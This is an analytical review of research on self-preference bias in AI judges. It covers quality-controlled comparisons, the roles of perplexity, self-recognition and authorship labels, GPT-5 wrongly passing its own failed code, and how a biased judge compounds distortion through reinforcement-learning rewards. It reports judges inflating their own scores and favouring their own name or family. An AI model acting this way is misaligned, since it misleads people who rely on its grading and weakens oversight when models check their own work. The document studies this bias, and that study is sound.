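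### How good is the control?

The comparison is fair only if the other model's losing answer is about as bad as the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues match answers by outcome, so both lost to the same rival, but one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. A strong judge's failures may be more persuasive than a weak model's, in which case some of the excess in the lower rows of the table is a correct judgment about quality.

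In one of several checks, they kept only controls that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge, like the second Sydney. Three of the 11 judges still showed an excess, averaged over mathematics, facts and programming: 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. The other eight were at or below zero. This is good evidence that something beyond a shared false belief influenced those three, although it could be a preference for their own way of explaining an answer.

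In another check, Roytburg and colleagues used only the two control models whose overall accuracy was closest to the judge's. The excess for Qwen2.5-72B was again 7.9 points, down from 12.8 with all controls. For Qwen2.5-32B it fell from 11.6 to 3.9 points, with a standard error just as large, so the true excess could easily be zero. Roytburg and colleagues regard these results as consistent with their main ones. They also suggest that mismatched quality explains part of the excess in large judges. The averages in these checks don't exactly match the main results (Gemma-2-27B has a positive excess on all three tests in the main results but a negative average in these checks), so they are better read as a rough indication.

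Matching is hardest for open-ended tasks. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points lower than other models' losing summaries. This test repeated an influential 2024 experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which had found that the same two models favoured their own summaries. The original finding may have been an artefact. But GPT-4's summaries were compared with those of later models such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may have been better.

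The controls included answers from models in the judge's own family, so a Qwen judge's treatment of its own mistake could be compared with its treatment of another Qwen model's mistake. If the judge favours both, the subtraction removes the family preference along with the noise. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without same-family controls and report only marginal differences. This suggests that those controls did little to distort their estimate of self-preference, but it isn't a test for family preference like the one by Awuni and colleagues.

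The headline results also cover only the comparisons that the judge's own answer deserved to lose. A biased judge might instead recognise its own good answers more readily than other models' good answers, which would give it a high $v$ rather than a high $u$. A developer who needs a ranking would want the same control for comparisons that the judge's own answer deserved to win.

Roytburg and colleagues measured how uncertain each judge was, meaning how close its votes were to 50–50. Judges that were uncertain about their own losing answers were similarly uncertain about other models', with a correlation of 0.85. This supports the view that hard questions produce much of the apparent bias. But authorship could still have an effect, since a judge could be equally unsure in both cases and still lean slightly towards its own answer.

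### Pairs of equal quality

A researcher can compare only equally good answers instead of correcting for quality afterwards. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval tasks. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

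In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375. A judge has little reason to prefer either answer, so if it keeps choosing its own in pairs like this, something other than quality is probably responsible.

Each judge compared its own answers with equally good ones in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge made it both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of its pairs. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues had each judge compare pairs of equally good answers from other models and counted how often it picked an answer designated in advance. LongCat's baseline was 43.4%, so its bias was 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme. It picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs,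 against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229. Both results are far outside what chance would produce.

Of the 20 models, 17 had a bias that was significant on at least two of three tests, and nine of those 17 were biased against their own answers. Some of these figures mean little because some of the models could hardly judge. Yang and colleagues also gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other, and seven models picked the better answer less than 80% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B picked it 51% of the time, so its bias of −0.001 is not a sign of fairness. Of the 13 models that reached 80%, six were biased towards their own answers by more than 0.08, four were biased against them by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

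Subtracting the baseline allows for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers. It doesn't allow for general preferences about style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their baseline counts each pair of other models' answers twice, with a different answer designated each time. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, one count is a hit and the other is a miss. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, and it can't exceed 0.5. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers would score well above its baseline, even if it favored other models' long answers just as much.

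AI judges also set the quality scores, and those scores are less precise than the cut-off requires. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, about twice the 0.25-point cut-off for treating two answers as equal. Averaging the two scores reduces the noise, and random errors should mostly cancel over the 1,000 or more pairs that each judge compared, but a taste that both scorers share would not. If both overrate Claude's style of answer, the other model's answer may actually be better in pairs scored as equal. Claude may then be right to prefer it, and its −0.229 would reflect the scorers' taste more than any bias of Claude's.

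Yang and colleagues had three experts sort 1,000 of the answers, chosen from cases near the cut-off, into groups of equal quality. The experts' groups matched the automated labels for 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable for hard cases, but it leaves about one label in five in dispute. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the disputed pairs favor or disadvantage any particular model. For now, the ranking of judges is more believable at its extremes than in the middle. The breakdown by type of task is hard to rely on, because one table gives Qwen3-235B-Thinking a bias of 0.86 on text generation and another gives it 0.336.

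A low or negative self-preference score for one model doesn't mean its successors will score low too. In Han and Kim's data, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured Anthropic's models, although the study tested family preference rather than self-preference.

### The same answer before different judges

Comparing how different judges rank the same answer also cancels out the effect of its quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studies medical answers, has every model rank all the answers to a question, including its own. It then subtracts the rank a model gives its own answer from the average rank outside judges give that answer. If three outside judges all rank an answer third and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the difference is +1.

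However, the outside judges also have answers in the ranking, and favouring their own can distort the comparison. Suppose four answers deserve the order P, Q, R, S. The judges that wrote P and Q rank them correctly, but those that wrote R and S each move their own answer to the top. Q's author ranks Q second, while the other three judges give it an average rank of 2.67, so Q's author appears to favour its own answer by two thirds of a place even though it is impartial. Using judges that have no answer in the ranking would avoid this.

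### Why the estimates differ

After correction, every one of these studies still finds some judges that favour themselves and some that don't. The measured bias ranges from zero to more than 40 points, partly because the studies use different denominators. Chen, Wei and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues use cases where the judge's own answer is worse. The DBG score covers all comparisons. Yang and colleagues count only pairs of equally good answers, where a small preference is most likely to change the verdict.

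This is also why the studies seem to disagree about large models. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to stick with their own wrong answers, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models were less biased, and Yang and colleagues found no clear link between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. The first two findings can both be right. A large model makes fewer mistakes and recognises more of them, so the total score it gives itself stays close to what it deserves. But it may still be more lenient towards itself than towards others on the mistakes it misses. Most of these judges date from 2024, and it is not yet clear whether the pattern holds for the newest models.

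The amount a judge adds to its own win rate depends on both how often its answer is worse and how large its excess is in those cases. A judge whose answer is worse in 5% of comparisons, with an excess of 20 points in those cases, adds one percentage point. A judge whose answer is worse in 60% of comparisons, with an excess of 5 points, adds three, so it distorts a ranking more even though its excess is a quarter of the size.

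The control removed 99% of the measured self-preference in mathematics, compared with 79% on general instructions and 68% on the truthfulness test. Open-ended tasks may leave more room for favouritism. But they are also the tasks for which models supply the reference verdicts and the controls are hardest to match, so some of the remaining self-preference may be measurement error.

The most useful measure for choosing a judge depends on the job. Someone running a leaderboard needs to know how much bias shifts the total win rate, and a strong judge may do well on that measure. Someone asking a model to check its own work needs to know how it treats its own mistakes. On that measure, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B each had an excess of about 20 points on at least one test, even though most of their votes for themselves were correct.

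## Why would a model favour its own text?

Roytburg and colleagues' control for hard questions shows how much a judge favours its own mistakes, but not why. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. A judge may favour familiar text, meaning text it could easily have written. It may recognise its own text and reward it for that reason. Or it may respond to being told in the prompt who wrote the text.

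Each explanation predicts something different. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should favour another author's text as much as its own when both are equally familiar. If recognition is the cause, the judge should not favour the other author's text even when it is equally familiar, and should favour its own text more as it gets better at spotting it. If the judge responds to stated authorship, it should favour whichever text is labelled as its own, even when the label is false.

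### Familiar text

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one, usually a likely one. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It can also read a finished text and calculate how likely it would have been to write each word. Perplexity combines these probabilities into a measure of how surprising the text is to that model:

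$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words, and $p_1$ to $p_N$ are the probabilities the model gives them, based on the question and the words before each one. Suppose a model gives each word of "Boil for ten minutes" a probability of 1/2. The perplexity is 2, as if the model had tossed a coin for every word. If the last word is "breaths" instead, with a probability of 1/32, the perplexity rises to 4.

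A model tends to choose words to which it assigns high probability, so its own answers usually have low perplexity for it. The same answers may have higher perplexity for another model.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested whether judges favour low perplexity in itself. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with two models' answers and a human vote. For each of six judges, all small open models from 2023, they calculated the perplexity of both answers, grouped the pairs by the difference, and compared the judge's choices in each group with the human votes. Four of the six judges (Koala, an Open Assistant model and two sizes of Vicuna) favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did.

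Incompetence alone wouldn't produce this result. People also chose the less surprising answer more often, perhaps because it was often better. Random errors would make a judge's preference for that answer weaker than people's, but the AI judges' preference was stronger.

Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, the four judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. On this evidence, the judges favoured their own text because it was familiar, and favoured equally familiar text from other models about as much.

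This account has two problems. First, longer answers tend to have lower perplexity, because the earlier words make the later ones easier to predict, and AI judges are known to favour long answers. Length could therefore explain part of the pattern. Second, the Open Assistant model favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, yet by the study's own measure it slightly underrated its own answers, so familiarity can't be the only influence on its verdicts.

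The biggest gap is that Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test their explanation on GPT-4, which had the highest self-preference of the eight models in the study, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. They later added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, but the data had no human votes on those models' own answers.

GPT-4's self-preference score is doubtful. GPT-4 agreed with human voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The score is the difference, 0.520. But voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, and when one side is usually better, many of the votes against it may be mistakes.

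Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95 of 100 comparisons, and voters pick the worse answer one time in ten. (Two such voters would agree with each other 82% of the time, about as often as the expert raters in Zheng and colleagues' study.) On average, they would vote for the other answer 14 times, and more than nine of those votes would be wrong. A perfect judge would agree with only 32% of the votes for the other answer but 99% of the votes for GPT-4, so its self-preference score would be 0.67, higher than GPT-4's, even though it had no bias.

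### Recognising its own work

The best-known evidence for recognition comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human summaries. They then showed each model pairs of summaries that included one of its own, and asked in separate prompts which summary it had written and which was better.

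When shown two summaries, GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. This ability depended on having two texts to compare. When GPT-4 saw one summary at a time, it almost always denied having written it, even when it had.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Both models exceeded 90% accuracy. Across the trained models, preference for their own summaries changed roughly linearly with recognition. Training on one of the two news sources also affected both measures on the other.

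Training might have changed the models in some other way, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained them on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models fell along the same line, which the researchers took as a sign that the training hadn't introduced a hidden cause.

Recognition and preference scores could also change together without recognition causing the preference. Both scores average the judge's probabilities over the two orders of the summaries, so a judge that always picks the first summary scores 50% on both. Before training, swapping the summaries reversed Llama 2's preference in 89% of cases and GPT-3.5's in 58%. Any training that made the judges less sensitive to order could move both scores away from 50%.

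A judge might also claim as its own whichever summary it considers better. Before any training, Llama 2 barely recognised its own work, yet on one of the two news sources its confidence that a summary was its own correlated at 0.73 with its preference for that summary. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was only 0.41. This suggests that a judge can rely on the same reaction to the text when deciding which summary is its own and which is better. Panickssery and colleagues checked whether training had made the models better writers and found that judges slightly preferred the summaries of the untrained versions, but this doesn't show how a judge decides which summary is its own.

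One of their arguments for self-preference doesn't require measuring quality. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% probability of being better than GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% probability of being better than GPT-4's. These add up to 130%, so at least one model must be overrating its own summaries, whichever writes better. The real figures also added up to more than 100%. However, this could happen without either model recognising its own text, if each wrote and judged by its own standard of a good summary.

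Panickssery and colleagues said that "disproportionate" self-preference is what matters for safety, and acknowledged that they hadn't controlled for quality. Roytburg and colleagues later did, and found no disproportionate self-preference on news summaries. Their matching was poor on that task, but the result leaves little for a model's recognition of its own text to explain.

The perplexity study does not refute the recognition study, because the models differ too much. Wataoka and colleagues found that small models gave their own text no extra credit for authorship, but those models may have had little ability to recognise it. GPT-4, the best at recognition, is missing from their perplexity analysis. A better test would use a strong model that can recognise its own answers and is open, so that researchers can calculate its perplexities. If it favoured its own answers over others with the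 same perplexity, length and quality, familiarity alone would not explain the preference.

### Repeating its own mistakes

A judge can also favour its own answer because it reaches the same conclusion again. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* gives the example of a multiple-choice question. To grade an answer, the judge in effect has to work out its own answer and compare the two. If the same model wrote both, they are more likely to match, whether or not they are right. The same would happen if a person took a test and later graded it themselves.

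The Decoder, a technology news site, reported similar findings. Researchers measured how similar models' errors were and found that judges tended to favour models whose errors resembled their own. This could also contribute to family preference, since related models often learn from similar data.

The comparison with another model's mistake removes only part of this effect. If a judge consistently identifies Sydney as the capital of Australia and the control answer is "Melbourne", it will accept "Sydney" more readily, and the difference will look like favouritism. The stricter check by Roytburg and colleagues avoids this problem by also requiring the two wrong answers to be the same. Most judges showed no excess self-preference in that check, so repeated mistakes may fully explain their apparent bias. The three that still favoured their own answers may have responded to the familiar wording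 of an explanation, or identified it as their own.

### When the prompt says who wrote it

Removing the judge's own prose makes the effect of a label easier to study. In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, each ingredient was a ready-made sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. The models chose ingredients but wrote nothing, so a judge couldn't recognise its picks by their wording.

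The picks still carried some trace of the model that made them. A simple classifier identified the right model for 50.7% of the lists, compared with 10% by chance. This trace was much stronger for some models than others. Two lists of 20 by GPT-5.5 typically had 11 or 12 ingredients in common, while two by Mistral Large 3 had fewer than three. Random picking would give about two.

In the blind test, judges scored their own lists 0.003 points higher on the seven-point scale than the lists' quality and each judge's strictness would predict (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). This figure excludes Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which gave almost every list one of two neighbouring scores. Including them raises the estimate to 0.18.

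The narrow interval rests on the assumption that every judge has the same bias. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges but let the bias differ between them, the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, and their biases varied a good deal. The average preference may well be zero, but some judges may favour their own lists while others mark them down.

Chae and colleagues see the blind result as evidence against familiarity, since a judge's own picks should be the most familiar to it. I think this evidence is weak, because perplexity depends on wording and order, and here other people supplied the sentences and the researchers shuffled them. Chae and colleagues also point out that the judges could have failed to recognise their own picks if the trace in the lists was too faint.

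The second experiment tested the labels. An honest label can't separate the effect of being told "this is yours" from the effect of the work actually being yours, because the two always occur together. Chae and colleagues therefore used a two-by-two design, in which half the labels were false. For each judge, they made 40 pairs, each matching one of its own lists with another model's list that it had scored almost the same when blind. (Each model had made only 30 lists, so some appeared in more than one pair.) The judge then scored every list under both labels, one list at a time. These are the average scores out of 7:

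| Who really chose the list | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the label moved the score by more than 0.4 points, while changing the real source made almost no difference. The source made so little difference partly by design, because the lists had been matched on their blind scores. Differences between the lists can't explain the label's effect, because each list appeared under both labels.

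The label affected judges differently. Six judges scored lists higher than in blind scoring when the lists were labelled as their own, and lower when they were labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their "own" lists, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the "other" model's lists, by 0.34 points. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered the "other" model's more. So a judge can favour itself without inflating the scores it gives its own text.

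When judges see real model names, the reputation of those names also affects the scores. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues with three commercial judges, in which the label "Claude" raised the scores of blog posts and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model was judging. Claude therefore appeared to favour itself and Gemini to penalise itself, but this may only reflect a bias about the names that both models shared.

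### From lists to prose

A list of story ingredients is very different from an essay, so Chae and colleagues repeated the label test on 90 research proposals. The ten models wrote the proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't one of the judges, rewrote them all in a similar style. The judges used a review form with scores from 1 to 10.

The "own" label again raised the overall score, but only by 0.20 points on this longer scale. It raised novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, had no clear effect on expected effectiveness, and lowered feasibility by 0.12. General favouritism should have raised feasibility too, so the label may also carry assumptions about what a judge's own ideas are like.

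The effect of labels therefore isn't limited to lists. The blind result is much harder to extend to ordinary answers, because both experiments removed most of the features that a blind judge could respond to, such as its own phrasing, its usual way of organising an argument and its habitual disclaimers. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it couldn't see the objects around the user. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. One case proves little, but it shows a kind of preference that neither of Chae and colleagues' experiments could have detected.

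### The judge's own name

Lehr and colleagues showed in word-list experiments that a model can favour a name it has been told is its own. They also tested whether the preference extends to the company behind the name. GPT-4o sorted 98% of the words in favour of OpenAI over Google when told that it was ChatGPT, but only 10% when told that it was Gemini.

Preferences for the companies' chief executives were harder to change. Even when told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o sorted only 38% of the words in favour of OpenAI's Sam Altman over Google's Sundar Pichai. This fell to 9% when it was told it was Gemini. What a model has learned about a famous person can evidently outweigh that person's link to the model.

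Reputation can't explain all of these results. Lehr and colleagues also told the models that they were "Kingo", a fictional model, and the models then favoured Kingo and its fictional maker, Ramp AI. In another test, they gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash no identity and replaced the model names with words such as "me" and "not me". Both models strongly associated "me" with pleasant words. This suggests that training had already linked the first person with good things, and that naming the model extended the link to that name. The link may come from human writing, though the experiments don't establish that.

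In the last set of experiments, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a candidate for a marketing job, a proposal for security software and the safety of a medical chatbot. The candidate's profile praised one AI model and dismissed another, and the two products each ran on a particular model. One line in the prompt told the judge which model it was, truthfully or not. Each of the 48 combinations ran 240 times, for 11,520 queries in total.

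The judges gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. For example, when GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it gave the medical chatbot 4.77 out of 7 for safety if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When GPT-4o was told that it was Gemini, the scores were 4.57 and 5.12. Gemini favoured the matching option in only eight of its 12 tests, and even when correctly identified as Gemini, it rated the Claude-powered chatbot as safer than the Gemini-powered one.

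Most of the differences were under a quarter of a point. Lehr and colleagues stress that the models' ratings vary little, so even a small shift separates the two options fairly often. They calculate that the ratings favoured the matching option 65.6% of the time. The judge rated one option at a time, so this figure comes from comparing ratings, not from counting choices. Instructing the judges to be neutral and unbiased in six of the tests barely changed the result.

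In some of these ratings, the judge may have been guessing at the user's preferences rather than favouring itself, which would be less troubling. An executive who asks ChatGPT for hiring advice has presumably chosen to use ChatGPT, so a candidate who dismisses it could look like a poor fit for that employer. The same reasoning might favour software that runs on a tool the customer already uses. This doesn't make the ratings appropriate, particularly for medical safety, but it could explain why the identity line affected them.

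These experiments also don't show that a judge favours text it wrote, since none of the options was its own work. They matter for judging because a label with the judge's name can produce self-preference only if the judge can identify that name as its own. Consumer chatbots usually receive their names in hidden instructions, but a judge used through a programming interface may not. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash through programming interfaces which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0. The same evaluation could therefore show a preference in a chatbot but none through a programming interface.

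### Blind and labelled judging

When the prompt identifies the author, that label is the best-supported cause of self-preference. Chae and colleagues changed only the label and found the effect in all ten of the recent models they tested. The size of the effect will vary with the task, as the research proposals show, but the judge doesn't need to have written the text or to recognise anything in it.

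Blind judging removes that cause only if authorship is hidden. A model that revises its own draft usually sees the draft in the conversation as something it has just written, which works much like an "own" label. An answer may also reveal its author, for instance by mentioning the company that trained the model.

If nothing reveals the author, repeated mistakes and familiar wording are more likely causes than recognition. Repeated mistakes probably matter most for questions with a right answer, where matching the wrong answers removed the excess self-preference for most judges. Familiar wording may matter more for essays and advice, but the direct evidence comes mainly from small, old models. Strong judges may still recognise their own text, although no experiment here has separated recognition from familiarity. Rewording the answers to hide authorship wouldn't separate them either, because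 it makes a judge's text both less familiar and harder to recognise.

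## What goes wrong when a biased judge grades AI outputs?

Developers use AI judges' verdicts to rank models and train new ones. The effect of bias on rankings is better documented, because one round of grading is enough to measure it. The most detailed measurements come from Pombal and colleagues, who had 12 models answer the same questions and then grade all the answers against checklists. The models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, three of Alibaba's Qwen 3, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

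### Passing one's own failures

Their measure uses only checklist items that an answer failed. It is the share of a judge's own failed items that the judge wrongly marks as met, divided by the same share for unrelated models' failed items. A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with both. The ratio doesn't show how lenient the judge is, since a judge that wrongly passed 60% and 40% would also get 1.5.

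On two of the three benchmarks, a program can determine the correct mark. IFEval has 541 prompts with verifiable instructions. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each hidden test became a checklist item, which gave 5,685 items for 177 problems. The judge had to decide by reading the code whether it would pass each test.

The IFEval ratios were mostly small. Eleven of the 12 were above 1, but only Gemma 3 27B's 1.08 and Qwen 3 235B's 1.30 were clearly more than chance. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but this came from seven wrong passes among only 32 failures. Some judges passed so many failures that they could hardly favour anyone. Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of unrelated models' failures, yet 89% of its verdicts were correct because most answers did follow the instructions.

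On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20.15 (95% interval 16.6 to 24.6), although it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

Both figures can be true because GPT-5 rarely wrote code that failed. Its programs failed 337 tests, and as a judge it wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38%. It wrongly passed only 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' programs failed. GPT-5 gave about 68,000 verdicts on the 12 models' code, so a judge that made only those 128 mistakes would still be about 99.8% accurate.

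For the same reason, a huge ratio can have a small effect on a ranking. The last column of this table multiplies the gap between a judge's two rates by the share of tests that its own code failed. The result is roughly the number of points out of 100 that the judge adds to its own score by treating its own failures differently from other models' failures.

| Judge | Tests its own code failed | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated failures wrongly passed | Ratio | Points added to own score |
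|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 337 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 578 | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 853 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,095 | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 953 | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −0.2 |

Maverick's ratio is lower than GPT-5's, but it adds more than three times as many points because Maverick's code failed six times as many tests. These figures leave out correct code that a judge wrongly failed, which matters especially for GPT-5 because only about a quarter of its mistakes as a judge were wrong passes.

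### Is the ratio of 20 favouritism?

A strong model's failures may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues found some evidence of this. The better a model was at programming, the more often the 12 judges misjudged its failed programs. So they grouped the programs by how often the judges had marked them correctly and calculated GPT-5's ratio within each group. It was about 14 and 15 in two of the harder groups and 7 in an easier one. In the next group, GPT-5 didn't wrongly pass any of its own failures.

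They also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Each comparison used fewer than 250 tests, so the intervals are wide (3.1 to 12.8 for Claude), but they are all well above 1.

Neither check rules out repeated mistakes as an explanation, since GPT-5 may misread a problem in the same way when writing a program and when grading it. A stricter check would have GPT-5 grade other models' programs that contain the same error. Without that check, the ratio is good evidence that GPT-5 is an unsafe checker of its own code, but weaker evidence that authorship is the reason.

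GPT-5 was 11.9 times as likely to wrongly pass a failure by GPT-oss-120B, a model from the same family, as one by an unrelated model. GPT-oss-120B was even more lenient with GPT-5's failures than with its own, with ratios of 8.95 and 5.97 respectively. These results could mean either that the two models favour each other's code or that they share the same misunderstandings.

Recognition may also play a part. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine openly available judges whether they had written each program. On programs they had in fact written, the judges' overall ratio was 1.88 when they said the program was theirs and 0.72 when they didn't. But as with the news summaries, the judges may have claimed whichever programs looked right to them.

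Making a judge more accurate doesn't necessarily make it impartial. With its default settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 84% accurate on IFEval and had a ratio of 0.98. When Pombal and colleagues set how much it should reason before answering, its accuracy rose to 92% at every level they tried, but its ratio rose to about 1.6. The ratio could have risen without the judge becoming more lenient with itself, if reasoning helped it catch more of the other models' failures than its own.

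### When the checklist is partly a matter of opinion

No program can grade HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, because some of its items concern facts but others concern things like tone. Pombal and colleagues instead used the majority vote of five of the judges, one from each family, as the reference verdict. This standard is rough and contains some of the bias it is meant to measure. For example, GPT-oss-120B, which was on the panel, had a ratio of exactly 1.00, but this rose to 1.30 when the researchers removed its vote from the reference.

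GPT-5, which wasn't on the panel, wrongly passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 1.54. When Pombal and colleagues compared it only with models of similar quality, the ratio was still 1.38.

They also measured how far each judge moved the final scores. For each model, they subtracted the panel's score from the judge's score, then adjusted for how strict the judge was on average. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many on the 100-point scale. Its rank didn't change, because it was already first on the panel's scores, with 71 points to GPT-oss-120B's 63. But GPT-5 also marked GPT-oss-120B down by 1.5 points, so its grading would widen the lead from about 8 points to about 14. Someone deciding whether GPT-5 was worth a higher price would overestimate how much better it was.

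Gemma 3 4B had the largest self-preference, 10.9 points, and also marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points. Together with its other errors, these would move Gemma 3 4B from tenth place to fifth, almost level with GPT-5. Few developers would choose such a small model to judge medical advice, but small models are cheap to run, and a benchmark of this size needs tens of thousands of verdicts for every model it ranks.

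Apart from these two, no judge changed its own score by more than 2.7 points, and five of the 12 lowered their own scores. A developer can't tell from the ratio whether a judge raised or lowered its own score, because the ratio and the score change pointed in opposite directions for seven judges. Gemma 3 27B had a ratio of 1.10 but lowered its own score by 1.1 points, while Llama 4 Scout had a ratio of 0.80 but raised its own by 2.6.

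Llama 4 Maverick shows how this can happen. It wrongly passed 17% of its own failures and 24% of unrelated models' failures. The ratio, 0.71, is the lowest of any judge and suggests that Maverick is biased against itself. But its score for itself was only 0.2 points too low, which could be chance. Maverick's medical answers were among the weakest, so it had far more of its own failures to pass. The lower rate and the larger number of failures nearly cancel in the total score, since Maverick wrongly passed about 4,270 of its own items, compared with an average of about 4,290 for each unrelated model.

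GPT-5, by contrast, wrongly passed 998 of its own items, slightly fewer than the average of 1,075 for each unrelated model. Wrong passes therefore can't explain its extra 4.6 points, unless the items it passed carried unusually high weights. GPT-5 was a strict judge, and when it disagreed with the panel, it was usually refusing credit that the panel had given. It apparently refused less credit to its own answers. The ratio can't detect this kind of favouritism because it excludes every item that an answer deserved to pass.

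Some of GPT-5's extra points may be deserved. The two Claude judges, which have no connection to GPT-5, also scored it higher than the panel did, by 1.0 and 1.9 points. Two members of the panel, Gemma 3 27B and Maverick, scored it much lower. So the panel may have scored GPT-5's answers too low, and the true excess may be closer to three points than five.

### Which items were most affected

Pombal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 212,000 verdicts, from 400 of the medical conversations, to find where authorship mattered most. Across the 12 judges, authorship had no clear overall effect, because some judges favoured themselves and others marked themselves down, and these biases cancelled out. But the effect varied with the topic.

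Items about communication were the most affected. The effect of authorship on the odds of a wrongly favourable verdict was 6.5 times as large for these items as for items with no topic label, though this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 1.1 to 38. The effect was about 2.1 times as large for emergency referrals and global health, and 1.5 times as large for complex answers. Bias on emergency referrals could be especially harmful, since the benchmark would make a model look safer than it is at telling people when to go to hospital.

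HealthBench also has negative items, which deduct points for faults such as wordiness. Judges were slightly more likely to overlook these faults in their own answers, with an effect 1.08 times as large as for positive items. The effect did not clearly differ between items testing accuracy, completeness and following instructions. A checklist of factual items therefore isn't necessarily safe from self-preference, which also fits the results on programming.

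### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning with an AI judge, the model being trained writes several answers to a question, and the judge scores each one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The adjusted model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point, so that it doesn't forget how to write normally. With the usual form of this penalty, the ideal result has an exact formula. If the starting model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the judge scores it $r(y)$, the fully trained model gives it with probability

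$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\propto$ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must still add up to 1.

Suppose a model writes half its answers in the judge's style and half in another style, and both halves are equally good. The judge scores answers from 0 to 1 and adds 0.05 for its own style. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the judge's style by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, so its share rises from 50% to 62%. A second run that starts from the new model multiplies the odds by the same factor again. The share reaches 73% after two runs and 92% after five. Each run raises the judge's average score without improving the answers.

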